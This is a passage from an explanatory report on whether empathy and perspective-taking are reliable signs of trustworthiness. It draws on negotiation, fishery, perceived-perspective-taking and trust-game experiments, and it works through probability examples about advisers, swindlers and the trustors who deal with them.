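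So a sign can screen out people who don't care and still let exploiters through. The widow could ask advisers for twenty evenings of their time, but kind advisers would give up long before the swindler did. This kind of sign is less reliable when there is a lot to steal, which is when she needs it most.

### Is empathy costly enough?

Empathy takes effort, and that effort can put people off. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Daryl Cameron and colleagues ran 11 studies with 1,204 participants, who chose repeatedly between a task that required empathy and one that did not. Participants tended to avoid empathy, and those who found it more effortful and unpleasant, or thought they were worse at it, avoided it more. This gives some support to the premise about effort in the argument from a friend's advice. If people usually avoid empathy when they have a choice, someone who makes the effort must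 have a reason to.

But a person could make the effort to empathize for money. Cameron and colleagues found that when they increased participants' sense of being good at empathy, the tendency to avoid it disappeared. The effort may therefore not deter swindlers, because practice should make it easier for them. The participants were also choosing whether to share other people's feelings, which may be the most unpleasant part of empathy. A swindler can skip that and just work out what his victim thinks. According to Shukla and Upadhyay, this takes more mental resources than an emotional response does, but someone who does it for a living can presumably manage it.

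To be a strong signal of good will, empathy would have to be much harder for people who lack good will, and it is probably only somewhat harder. Listening to someone you like is less tedious, and you are more likely to remember what she said. A bored swindler may forget the name of his victim's grandchild, but he can make up for this by taking notes.

### Updating on an attentive manner

We can divide trustees into people with good will, indifferent people and exploiters. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with good will, 30 per cent of indifferent people and 90 per cent of exploiters show close, accurate attention to the trustor's situation. These figures are invented, but their order is plausible because some kind people are clumsy, most indifferent people don't bother, and exploiters depend on appearing attentive.

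A woman might meet advisers in one of two settings. In the first, she meets them through friends who have used them for years, and 5 per cent are exploiters. In the second, a newspaper has reported that she inherited some money, and strangers have started to ring her about investments. Thirty per cent of these callers are exploiters.

| Group | Show the sign | Through friends: before | Through friends: after | Strangers: before | Strangers: after |
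|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good will | 80% | 70% | 82% | 50% | 55% |
| Indifferent | 30% | 25% | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| Exploiters | 90% | 5% | 7% | 30% | 37% |

The "after" figures come from counting the advisers who show the sign. If she met 1,000 advisers through friends, 700 would have good will, and 560 of those would show the sign, as would 75 of the 250 indifferent advisers and 45 of the 50 exploiters. Of these 680 attentive advisers, 560, or 82 per cent, would have good will. If 1,000 strangers phoned her instead, the attentive ones would include 400 with good will, 60 who were indifferent and 270 exploiters, so only 55 per cent of them would have good will.

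In both settings, someone who takes the other person's perspective is much less likely to be indifferent but more likely to be an exploiter. Among the strangers, the probability of good will rises by five percentage points and that of exploitation by seven. If an exploiter would cost the woman her savings and an indifferent adviser only some fees, she may be worse off relying on an attentive stranger than on a caller chosen at random.

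The likelihood ratio for good will also differs between the settings, although each group behaves the same way in both. Through friends, 40 per cent of people without good will show the sign, so the ratio is 80/40, or 2. Among strangers, 66 per cent do, so the ratio is about 1.2. The ratio is lower among strangers because exploiters make up more of the people without good will. If exploiters make up five-sixths of that group, the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing about good will from the sign. If they make up more than that, an attentive manner is evidence against good will.

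If one of the strangers calls and shows no interest in her situation, the probability that he is an exploiter falls from 30 to 11 per cent, but the probability that he is indifferent rises from 20 to 52 per cent. He is probably not after her inheritance, but he is unlikely to advise her well.

### Signs that a swindler would find expensive

Mimicry is also a problem for honest people, because others may not be able to tell them from the mimics. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones distinguishes basic trustworthiness, which a person can have without anyone noticing, from "rich" trustworthiness, which also requires the person to signal it correctly. We want the rich kind, she argues, because trustworthiness that nobody can recognise is no use to us. She doesn't think words are enough to signal it, and quotes Baier's remark that we can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will,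 since either we trust the speaker already or we need some cause to.

Jones adds that signalling well requires understanding what the other person will count as a signal, which takes the kind of perspective-taking that swindlers are good at. But Jones also thinks that richly trustworthy people know the limits of their competence and don't signal abilities they lack. If someone trusts them with something they can't or won't do, they tell her that her trust is misplaced and invite her to withdraw it. An honest adviser might tell a client that he understands pensions but not inheritance tax, and that she should ask someone else about her house. This is better evidence of trustworthiness than sympathy is, because the adviser gives up some of the trust that a mimic would be trying to gain. It isn't proof, since a patient swindler might also decline to advise on the house so that she will trust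 him with her savings.

Advice that goes against the adviser's interests works on the same principle. Suppose one of the callers hears about the woman's inheritance and tells her to pay off her mortgage, which would earn him nothing. Perhaps 40 per cent of callers with good will would give this advice if it were the best available, compared with 10 per cent of the indifferent and 2 per cent of exploiters. With the same starting figures for strangers, the probability of good will rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the probability of exploitation falls from 30 to 3 per cent. The advice is strong evidence of good will because exploiters almost never give it, even though most callers with good will don't give it either. If a caller doesn't give it, the probability of good will falls only to 39 per cent.

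The cost to the adviser has to be large compared with what he could still take. A swindler will give up a £50 commission, or pay his victim a high return on a small first investment, if that gets her to hand over the rest of her money. In the mortgage case, the advice would put the money out of the adviser's reach.

The evolutionary theorists Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) argue in *Cooperating to show that you care* that making a sacrifice to help someone can be an honest signal that the helper has a stake in that person's welfare. Helpers with such a stake benefit when the other person does well, which makes up for some of the sacrifice. Sitting with your mother for a Saturday is a smaller sacrifice for a friend who will be happier if you get the job. A swindler gains nothing from your happiness, so he has to make up for the whole Saturday with money he takes from you.

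Timing matters too, because people can't fake a sign for an audience they don't expect. In *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014), participants in an experiment first decided how much money to share with someone who had no say in the matter. They didn't know they would later play a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other may keep it, so they had no reason to give generously just to look trustworthy. Outside the laboratory, a trustor can ask how an adviser treated clients who had nothing left to invest, or how a friend behaved before the trustor inherited money.

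The trustor can also choose a test in which the trustee has much more to lose if he is cheating. If she asks to show the contract to her own accountant and to keep the money with an independent bank, an honest adviser loses perhaps a week, while a swindler loses the whole £80,000. The swindler therefore has to refuse, however well he understands her, and he will probably tell her that the request hurts him. Passing the test is strong evidence that an adviser isn't stealing, but weak evidence of good will, since an honest adviser who doesn't care about her at all would agree just as readily.

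## Negotiators and group members told to take the other side's view

Unlike a swindler, most people who try to see someone else's side haven't already decided to exploit that person, so a trustor would want to know how the effort changes ordinary people's behaviour. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning some people to take another person's perspective and others not to. The two groups then start out equally kind and greedy on average, so a clear difference in their later behaviour must come from the perspective-taking.

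### Judging less, taking more

In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied groups that had to divide a scarce resource. People in such groups often believe they deserve more than their fair share. Thinking about the other members' views made participants say it would be fair to take less, but they then took more.

The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes an experiment in which participants divided high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. Half of them estimated only how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half thought about what would be fair for the others and wrote down a fair amount for everyone. They named smaller fair shares for themselves than the first half did, but took more of the chips.

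In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes another experiment, which simulated a real conflict over cod in the North Atlantic. The four people in each session represented different fishing groups. They saw how many fish the stock needed to survive, how many each group could catch, and what else each could fish for if the cod ran out. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, and then each person reported how much their group would catch the next year. People destroyed the fishery fastest in the sessions where they first considered how much each of the others, given their different interests, would think it fair to catch.

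When people consider the minds of competitors, they expect selfishness and become more selfish themselves in response, which Epley and colleagues call "reactive egoism". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) write of "cynical theories" about how others will behave.

Someone could sincerely judge that he deserves less and still take more. Suppose a fishery can sustain a catch of 100 tonnes a year, and its four skippers agree that 25 tonnes each would be fair. A skipper who expects the others to keep to 25 has a reason to do the same, because there will then be fish next year. But suppose he thinks about the others' debts and crews and concludes that each of them will land 35 tonnes. Their combined catch of 105 tonnes would make the stock collapse whatever he did. He may still believe that 25 is fair, but keeping to it would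 now reduce his catch without saving the stock, so he lands 40.

According to Epley, fishermen tend to overestimate how selfish other fishermen are, and opponents in general have inaccurate views of each other. When people think harder about someone they have misjudged, the mistake matters more.

The increase in taking was smaller in cooperative settings. This fits the explanation, since people who expect others to hold back have less reason to take extra before others do. But a smaller increase doesn't show that perspective-taking made people generous.

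A trustor often hears what someone thinks is fair before she sees what he does. A business partner might tell her that he has thought about how things look from her side and believes he should take less than half of the profits. He may mean it, but people in these experiments made the same kind of judgment and then took more. Unlike a swindler, he may take more to protect himself against what he expects her to do. If so, she could reassure him by limiting what she can take, which would make no difference to a swindler.

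### A petrol station and a job offer

In a negotiation, knowing what the other side wants can help both sides. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), MBA students bargained over the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed help to pay for a sailing trip and would want work afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. If they learned about each other's needs, they could agree on a lower price and a future job for the seller.

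In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs reached such a deal. The students filled in a personality questionnaire a week later, and pairs who reported more habitual perspective-taking had been more likely to succeed. The evidence was borderline, because chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about one time in twenty. Pairs who reported more empathic concern had done slightly worse, but this could easily be chance. When Galinsky and colleagues analysed the roles separately, only the buyer's perspective-taking predicted a deal. They suggest this is because the buyer has to draw out the seller's plans and see how those plans could be useful.

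The second study used the same exercise with 76 new pairs but varied the buyers' instructions. Some buyers were told to try to understand what the seller was thinking and what he wanted from the sale, others to try to understand what he was feeling, and a control group to concentrate on their own role. Galinsky and colleagues call the first two conditions "perspective taking" and "empathy", but both are perspective-taking as this report uses the term, which covers understanding either thoughts or feelings. Buyers in these two conditions were not told to care about the seller.

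In the third study, 73 pairs played a recruiter and a job candidate who had to settle eight issues. The recruiters received similar instructions. The two sides wanted opposite things on two issues, such as salary, and the same thing on two others, such as working in San Francisco. On the remaining four, they could gain by trading. For example, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while holiday time was worth 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to the recruiter. If they compromised halfway on both, each would get about 2,800 points. If the candidate got the bonus she wanted and the recruiter got the holiday time he wanted, each would get 4,000.

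| Focus of the buyer or recruiter | Petrol station: pairs with a deal | Seller's satisfaction with treatment (1–7) | Job offer: recruiter's points | Job offer: candidate's points | Job offer: joint points (maximum 13,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 39% | 5.0 | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Other side's feelings | 54% | 6.3 | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Other side's thoughts | 76% | 5.7 | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

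Buyers who considered the seller's thoughts reached a deal almost twice as often as the control group. Buyers who considered the seller's feelings reached one 54 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. In the job negotiation, considering the candidate's thoughts raised the joint score by 1,189 points over the control group, and 484 of those points went to the candidate. This gain did not require the recruiter to feel good will towards her. Even a recruiter who cares only about his own score has a reason to find out that she wants the bonus, because he can trade it for what he wants.

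Galinsky and colleagues also conclude that perspective-takers claimed more for themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. These recruiters averaged 705 points more than the control group, but individual scores varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The difference was significant only when the analysis held the candidate's score constant, and that analysis is largely another test of whether the pair created more points. The perspective-taking recruiters took 51 per cent of the joint points, compared with 50 per cent for the control group, so there is little sign that they exploited the candidates.

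Recruiters who considered the candidate's feelings took only 43 per cent. Their candidates scored 1,173 points more than candidates who faced the control group. The recruiters averaged 423 points less than those in the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. This result is closer to what a trustor would hope for from good will. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that a negotiator would do best individually by taking the perspective of an opponent who already feels empathy for him. They didn't test that pairing, but a soft-hearted trustor dealing with a cool and perceptive trustee would be in the opponent's position.

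Sellers were most satisfied with their treatment when buyers considered their feelings. But buyers who considered the seller's thoughts reached a deal more often, in 76 per cent of negotiations compared with 54 per cent for those who considered her feelings, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A seller who judged buyers only by how well they treated her might therefore prefer one who was less likely to find a deal that worked for her.

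The negotiators also had protection that trustors often lack, because a seller or candidate could correct a mistaken guess and refuse a bad offer. In the fishing experiment, people considered the others' views after the conference had ended, and then each chose a catch alone. A client who has already entrusted her savings to an adviser is in a position more like that of the other fishermen than that of the seller.

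### Competitors and colleagues

Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues (2013), in *From Glue to Gasoline*, compared the effects of perspective-taking in competitive and cooperative relationships. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 MBA students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, then imagined entering a negotiation with that person. Some thought about how they would approach the negotiation, and others imagined the tactics the other person would use. They then rated their own willingness to use ethically questionable tactics.

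Among students who had recalled a competitor, those who imagined the other person's tactics were more willing to behave unethically. Asking people to imagine an opponent's tactics is likely to make them suspicious, so this is a narrow kind of perspective-taking. But the same instruction did not make students who had recalled a cooperative partner any more willing to behave unethically. The experiment had 70 students across four conditions, an average of fewer than 20 in each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

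Students might also say that they would use a dirty trick but not do it. In another experiment, 233 MBA students therefore had an opportunity to cheat. After similar exercises, they had four minutes to solve four anagrams and then reported how many they had solved. Two of the anagrams had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Perspective-takers exaggerated more if they had recalled a competitor than if they had recalled a cooperative partner.

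Pierce and colleagues explain the unethical behaviour as self-protection. They say that in competition the golden rule becomes "do unto others as you think they will try to do unto you". That could explain deceiving an opponent, but lying about an anagram doesn't protect anyone from a competitor. Thinking about a rival may also make people more willing to take any available advantage. That would be worse for a trustor, because the perspective-taker might cheat someone who poses no threat.

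Taking another person's view can carry risks even when people cooperate. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, studied how people share credit for joint work. When people each estimate their own contribution, the total often exceeds 100 per cent, as earlier researchers found when they asked married couples about housework. In one of their four experiments, Caruso and his colleagues surveyed people who had co-written academic articles, and 197 replied. Some estimated only their own share of the work, while others first considered what each co-author had done.

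Across the experiments, considering other people's contributions reduced these inflated claims. But it also left high contributors less satisfied and less interested in working together again than low contributors. This effect was especially strong in cooperative groups. People who think carefully about a colleague's contribution to a project may notice that it was small.

This matters on Hardin's account, in which a trustee is trustworthy because he wants the relationship to continue. If a hard-working colleague looks closely at your contribution and loses interest in working with you, he has less reason to take your interests into account. Listing what a co-author contributed isn't quite the same as imagining how the work looked to her, though. A colleague who also imagined her trying to write a chapter with a newborn at home might be more forgiving.

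### Which results have held up?

The broadest check on these findings is Longmire and Harrison's (2018) meta-analysis, *Seeing Their Side Versus Feeling Their Pain*, which combined 304 independent samples to separate the effects of perspective-taking and empathic concern at work. Both made people more supportive of others, but concern had the stronger effect. In negotiations and other strategic interactions, perspective-taking helped people gain more for themselves, while concern was a disadvantage.

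They also examined situations in which one person's gain is another's loss, and found that the effect of perspective-taking weakened or reversed. They conclude that perspective-taking in these situations leads people to take advantage of others. The effect of empathic concern did not depend on such conflict in the same way. This much larger body of evidence therefore supports the original experiments' finding that the effect of perspective-taking depends on whether interests conflict. It also supports the contrast Galinsky and colleagues drew between understanding opponents and feeling for them.

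The average effects in negotiation seem small. *Working Together is Easier if You Can Distinguish Perspective-Taking From Empathy*, a summary from Harrison's business school, Texas McCombs, reports that perspective-taking improved negotiators' own results by 3 per cent or more and that empathy reduced them by an average of 5 per cent. In Galinsky and colleagues' job negotiation, the corresponding differences were 13 and 8 per cent.

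The meta-analysis gives less support to the details of reactive egoism. It is consistent with the finding that perspective-takers take more in competition, but an overall average cannot show whether they do so because they expect others to be selfish. It also does not show that the same people judge that they deserve less.

*When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) extended the negotiation results to other tasks. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2008 paper, so this was not an independent test. In one study, which Scientific American describes, players of a war game decided each round whether to disarm or attack. Those who habitually took others' perspectives did well, while those high in empathy did worse because of it. In another, undergraduates met in groups of three and secretly chose partners for a round that could earn them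 money. Empathy helped more in this task, because players needed someone to choose them back.

Whether a trait helps a negotiator is a separate question from whether it helps the people who deal with him. The war-game players whose empathy hurt their results were probably the safest opponents to face. But a trustor also has to consider whom the trustee feels empathy for. The Texas McCombs summary warns that a manager who becomes too absorbed in one employee's feelings may treat the others unfairly when awarding promotions or bonuses. The manager's concern for that employee, however sincere, offers little reassurance to a colleague competing for the same promotion.

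### Imagining and asking

The argument from a friend's advice depends on the assumption that an adviser who tries to imagine your perspective is more likely to find what suits you. Epley doubts that trying helps. He and his collaborators asked 104 couples to predict each other's answers to 20 questions about their attitudes, such as whether they liked to pay in cash. Without special instructions, people's predictions correlated at 0.5 with their partner's answers and were off by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When people first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and tried to see things from their partner's point of view, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the average error rose to 1.7.

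Other people in the study discussed the questions with their partners before making predictions, and this cut the error nearly in half. *Perspective Mistaking* reports 25 experiments on whether taking someone's perspective improves understanding. Eyal, Steffel and Epley likewise conclude there that accuracy requires getting another person's perspective instead of imagining it.

Perspective-taking may have worked better at the petrol station because buyers had up to 50 minutes to ask why the owner was selling and find out about the sailing trip. Galinsky and colleagues' opening example also involves knowledge of an opponent. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its nuclear weapons, which let Khrushchev say he had saved the island. The idea came from Tommy Thompson, an adviser who had lived with Khrushchev.

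So someone who asks what you want is more likely to understand you than someone who confidently tells you how you must feel. But a trustee can use that understanding to help or harm you, and the more accurate it is, the more it matters whether he gains when you do.

### How conflict changes the likelihood ratio

Suppose that 100 buyers consider the seller's thoughts and another 100 concentrate on their own role. At the rates in the petrol-station experiment, 76 of the first group and 39 of the second would reach a deal. Buyers who considered the seller's thoughts would then account for 66 per cent of the 115 deals and 28 per cent of the 85 failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 66/28, or about 2.3. A seller who learned that her buyer had considered her thoughts could raise her estimate of the chance of a deal from 58 to 76 per cent.

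Suppose that 200 people each divide a fund with a partner who cannot check what they take, and that half of them consider the partner's view first. Of these 100, 60 take more than their share, compared with 45 of the other 100. These figures are invented, but the difference follows the direction that Epley and colleagues found. People who considered their partner's view would make up 42 per cent of those who took a fair share or less and 57 per cent of those who took too much, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for fair treatment. A partner who learns that someone considered her view should therefore lower her estimate of fair treatment from about 48 to 40 per cent.

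Both ratios concern how the trustee will behave, which is separate from whether the trustee has good will. The buyer who offers the seller a job may care only about finding a manager. Outside the laboratory, people also choose whether to take someone's perspective, and in a negotiation those who do may be the ones with the most to gain.

Many relationships combine shared and conflicting interests, so before you trust someone because they understand you, you need to know which interests they will use that understanding to serve. Suppose you tell an estate agent that you need to move by June because your daughter is changing schools. If he wants the best price for you, he can look for a buyer who can complete by then. If he hopes to sell your house cheaply to a friend, he has learned when you are likely to accept a low offer. He might ask the same sympathetic questions about the school in either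 case, so it would be more useful to find out how he is paid and whether he is connected to the buyer.

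## People told that a stranger has taken their perspective

If the estate agent asks about your daughter's new school, you can't tell whether he is picturing the move from your side, but you will probably warm to him if you believe he is. In the petrol-station negotiation, sellers felt best treated by buyers who had considered their feelings. Nobody had told the sellers which buyers had done so, so they may have been responding to anything those buyers did differently. To isolate the effect of believing that someone has taken your perspective, an experimenter has to change that belief and keep everything else the same.

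In six experiments, Goldstein, Vezich and Shapiro told people that a stranger had taken their perspective (*Perceived Perspective Taking*, 2014). They use "perceived perspective taking" to mean the belief that someone else has taken your perspective, whether or not anyone has.

### A reader who did not exist

In the first experiment, 190 people recruited online exchanged a few pleasantries with a partner called "R.B." and then wrote about a time when a boss had treated them unfairly. The researchers told half of them that R.B. had been randomly assigned to imagine the event from the writer's side, and R.B.'s reply read, "I could really put myself in your shoes in that situation." They told the others that R.B. had instructions to stay neutral, and the reply read, "I made sure to read your story objectively." The researchers had invented R.B., so no one had actually tried to take the writers'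 perspective.

The next three experiments varied this design. In the second, R.B. seemed to have taken the writer's perspective without any instruction, and the comparison group learned only that R.B. had been able to read the story. In the third, students wrote about a recent stressful experience, often an exam, and then decided how much of a $1 bonus to share with R.B. In the fourth, participants chose who would go first in a game that the first player usually won. The winner got a place in a $10 lottery, so offering R.B. the first turn counted as help. The fifth compared a successful attempt at perspective-taking with a failed one.

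| What participants believed about R.B. | Liking (1–7) | Self-other overlap (1–7) | Empathy credited to R.B. (1–7) | Help given to R.B. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to take their perspective / to stay objective | 5.2 / 4.6 | 3.4 / 2.8 | 5.3 / 3.7 | not measured |
| Took their perspective / just read the story | 5.3 / 4.6 | 3.5 / 2.6 | 5.1 / 3.9 | not measured |
| Chose to take their perspective / to stay objective (students) | not reported | not reported | not reported | 34% / 21% of the bonus |
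| Chose to take their perspective / to stay objective (game) | 5.5 / 4.8 | 3.9 / 3.1 | 5.8 / 3.9 | 62% / 39% offered the first turn |
| Tried and succeeded / tried and failed | 5.7 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 2.9 | 5.7 / 3.2 | 52% / 33% offered the first turn |

Self-other overlap here means feeling similar or connected to the other person. Goldstein and colleagues measured it with questions about similarity and closeness, and by asking participants to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. They argue that people like a perspective-taker more because they believe that this person feels empathy for them, and because they feel greater overlap with someone who has imagined living through their experience. In the first two experiments, perceived empathy and overlap together statistically accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase in liking. But the researchers did not manipulate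 either one separately, and they accept that people might feel overlap with R.B. because they already like R.B.

Participants don't seem to have weighed R.B.'s message very carefully as evidence of good will. The first and fourth experiments used the same two messages, but R.B. was following a random instruction in the first and seemed to have a choice in the fourth. You can learn much more about a person from what she chooses to do than from what a researcher assigns her to do. The message raised liking by 0.64 points in the first experiment and 0.67 in the fourth. If people mainly cared about R.B.'s motives, we might expect a bigger difference, though comparing separate experiments is only a rough test, and someone who follows an instruction wholeheartedly may still deserve some credit.

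Liking someone, or giving her 34 cents, is also not the same as trusting her. Wang and Todd (2020), in *Evaluations of Empathizers Depend on the Target of Empathy*, cite an experiment that comes closer to measuring trust. People who imagined being bullied were more willing to trust and forgive the bully if they believed he had taken their perspective when he renounced bullying. This supports the idea that trustors treat perspective-taking as a reason to trust, but it doesn't show whether they are right to. The results for R.B. don't show this either, because R.B. had no motives that participants could be right or wrong about.

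### When the attempt fails

In the fifth experiment, R.B. always claimed to have tried to take the participant's perspective. Some participants read that R.B. had succeeded, and others read that R.B. "just couldn't" see things from their side. The second group liked and helped R.B. much less (last row of the table). Goldstein and colleagues conclude that effort alone does not produce the benefits.

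This experiment had no group in which R.B. made no attempt, so it doesn't directly show that people give no credit for a failed attempt. But people who heard about the failure liked R.B. about as much as the comparison groups in the earlier experiments did, which suggests that they gave little or none. They may also have taken the failure as criticism. If you describe how your boss humiliated you and a stranger replies that she can't see it from your side, she might seem to be siding with your boss.

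People can also reject a stranger's claim to understand their perspective. In the sixth experiment, 343 students read an interview with a candidate for student president who promised to keep fees low. In one version, he added that he could put himself in his fellow students' shoes and feel their pain. This claim raised students' willingness to vote for him from 4.4 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale when he came from a middle-class family, but lowered it from 3.6 to 3.0 when he came from a very wealthy one. Students also thought the wealthy candidate was less able to take their perspective if he claimed he could.

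So the students checked the claim against what they knew about the candidate. But they were judging whether he could understand them, and Goldstein and colleagues did not measure whether the students thought he was sincere. A middle-class candidate who only wanted the office could have used the same words and gained the votes.

All the stories in these experiments involved mistreatment or stress, and R.B. had nothing to gain from the writer's troubles. Goldstein and his co-authors suspect that people competing for something scarce would be less pleased to learn that a rival was taking their perspective, because they might think the rival was working out their strategy. Such wariness would be sensible, given what happened to the simulated cod fishery.

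### Trying and understanding in couples

Partners in a long relationship have more evidence about each other than one message from a stranger provides. In *Eye of the Beholder*, Cohen, Schulz and colleagues (2012) filmed 156 heterosexual couples as they discussed occasions when one partner had upset the other. Both partners then watched six half-minute clips of the most emotional moments. For each clip, they rated their own emotions, guessed their partner's, and rated how hard their partner was trying to understand them. The researchers measured the accuracy of each person's guesses by correlating them with the partner's own ratings.

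Women's satisfaction with the relationship correlated at 0.43 with their belief that their partner was trying, and at 0.30 with how accurately he read their negative emotions. Their belief was also more strongly linked to satisfaction than his accuracy was in a model that included both partners' scores, though the difference was only borderline significant. Men's satisfaction correlated about equally with their belief that their partner was trying (0.24) and with how accurately she read their negative emotions (0.26).

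Two differences may explain why the women's results seem to conflict with the finding that strangers get little credit for trying. R.B. announced the failure, whereas a man who misreads his partner usually doesn't know it, and she may not find out either. Effort may also matter more in a relationship. A partner who keeps trying to understand you during an argument has a harder task than someone reading a paragraph, and he may have done it many times before.

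Women's belief that their partners were trying to understand them was only weakly related to whether the partners did, correlating at 0.15 with the partners' accuracy about the women's negative emotions and 0.01 with their accuracy about the positive ones. A partner could have been trying hard and getting it wrong. Cohen and colleagues didn't separately measure actual effort, so we can't tell how often the women were right that their partners were trying. We also can't tell whether the belief made the women happier with the relationship, because people who are already happy may give their partners more credit.

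### A confident description or a question

R.B. got credit for claiming to have succeeded at perspective taking, but people are bad at judging whether they have. Eyal and colleagues described several of their accuracy tests to 336 people before running the experiments, and about 68 per cent predicted that taking the other person's perspective would improve performance. Across the first 15 experiments, which included judging emotions from faces and spotting fake smiles and lies, participants told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so but scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than participants given no special instructions. The results varied between experiments.

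In the couples experiment, participants also estimated how many of their partner's 20 answers they had predicted exactly.

| Method | Thought they got right | Got right |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| Imagined the partner's perspective | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Asked the partner about every item | 14.8 | 8.6 |

People who imagined their partner's perspective were the most overconfident. Asking, which the researchers call "perspective getting", helped only with the items that people asked about. The review *Through a Looking Glass Darkly* concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. So someone who says she knows just how you feel may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

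Well-meaning, experienced people can still misjudge how others will react. Epley describes how 1,167 retired American officers warned that letting gay soldiers serve openly would eventually "break the All-Volunteer Force". They had long military experience, and many of them presumably cared about the soldiers. The Pentagon instead surveyed 115,052 serving soldiers, of whom 70 per cent expected no effect or a positive one. A year after the policy changed, a study called the result a "non-event".

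This gives a trustor some reason to prefer being asked about her feelings to being told confidently what they are. Suppose your father has died. You hadn't spoken to him for ten years, and you mostly dread the paperwork. When you go back to work, one colleague tells you that you must be heartbroken and that she knows how empty the house feels. Another asks whether you would rather talk about it or get on with the day. The first colleague may be a kind woman who has described her own grief. But someone who wanted only to seem kind could have made the same remark, and if you had been close to your father, it would probably have convinced you that she cared.

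A colleague who wants to help you needs to know what would help, so she has a reason to ask. You can then see what she does with your answer, as you could with the friend who wrote about Leeds.

Eyal and colleagues assigned participants either to ask questions or to imagine the other person's perspective, so the experiments do not show that caring people ask more questions. Questions also take little effort to ask, and a swindler needs the answers. Learning where your father kept his savings is far more useful to him than learning whether you want to talk about your father.

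An honest friend who begins, "I can't imagine what this is like for you," also risks being liked less. She may well be right, and admitting it is a good first step towards asking. But R.B. made a similar admission, without going on to ask anything, and lost almost a full point of liking. A friend who then asks what you need might do better, but these experiments did not test that.

### Empathy for someone the observer dislikes

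We also form impressions of people by watching how they treat others. In 2017 the *New York Times* published a profile of a white nationalist that described his wedding registry and his taste in music. Wang and Todd recount that readers attacked the journalist for showing him empathy. The two psychologists then ran seven experiments on how observers judge people who empathise, with more than 3,000 participants in all, according to UC Davis.

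In the first experiment, participants read about a conversation between two women who had just met. Ann organised events for either a children's hospital or the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, and she was losing sleep over one event. Beth replied either that she felt for Ann and could put herself in her shoes, or "Okay, I see." In the third experiment, Ann instead reported a successful event and a pay rise, and Beth either shared her excitement or gave the same flat reply. Participants rated Beth's warmth. They also rated how much they respected, liked and trusted her and wanted to be her friend, and these ratings formed a single measure.

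| Ann's employer and news | Respect, liking and trust for Beth: empathic / flat reply | Warmth of Beth: empathic / flat reply |
|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital, stress | 5.3 / 4.5 | 5.7 / 4.4 |
| Aryan Nations, stress | 4.0 / 3.8 | 4.9 / 4.4 |
| Children's hospital, success | 5.2 / 3.4 | 5.6 / 3.0 |
| Aryan Nations, success | 3.6 / 4.1 | 4.5 / 4.1 |

Observers always found Beth warmer when she empathised with Ann. But when Ann worked for Aryan Nations, empathising with her stress did not significantly raise observers' respect for Beth, and sharing her excitement lowered it. The result for stress was similar in a milder contrast, where Ann campaigned for or against vaccination. Empathy clearly raised respect for Beth only when Ann supported vaccines.

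Goldstein and colleagues had found no such benefit among observers. The 189 people who read R.B.'s message to another writer liked R.B. about equally whether R.B. had taken the writer's perspective or just read the story. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that people respond mainly when the perspective is their own. Wang and Todd's results suggest that this conclusion is too narrow, though part of the difference may come from the flat reply, "Okay, I see," which is a rather cold response to someone who has just said that she can't sleep.

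In three further experiments, Ann was portrayed negatively, and Beth either empathised with her or condemned her. Observers respected Beth less for empathising when Ann's stress came from her white supremacist job. But in the last experiment, when the stress came from cancer, they respected Beth more for empathising than for condemning.

Observers therefore don't object to all empathy with people they dislike. They may take sympathy about the job as a sign that Beth tolerates what Ann does there. Someone whom Aryan Nations wants to drive out of the country would then have good reason not to rely on Beth, however warm she is. Sympathy about Ann's cancer would give him no such reason.

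## What predicts trustworthy behaviour in trust games

The observers in Wang and Todd's experiments said how much they would trust Beth, but she was fictional, so there was no way to test whether she deserved it. To learn who honours trust, researchers have to give people a chance to gain by betraying it and watch what they do.

### Two games in which betrayal can pay

In the trust game, the trustor starts with some money and can send any part of it to an anonymous trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. In the best-known version, the trustor has $10 and the experimenter triples what she sends, so the trustee receives $30 if she sends it all. He could return $15, leaving them both better off than if she had sent nothing, or keep all $30.

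In *Trust Games and Beyond*, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) explain that if everyone were selfish, the trustee would return nothing, the trustor would foresee this and send nothing, and both would miss the gain. Real players send and return far more. They seem to mind being betrayed as well as losing money. In an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser, players could take a safe payoff of 10 or a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. They demanded better odds when another player decided the outcome than when a lottery did. Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance would lead us to expect this, since a lottery can disappoint people without betraying them.

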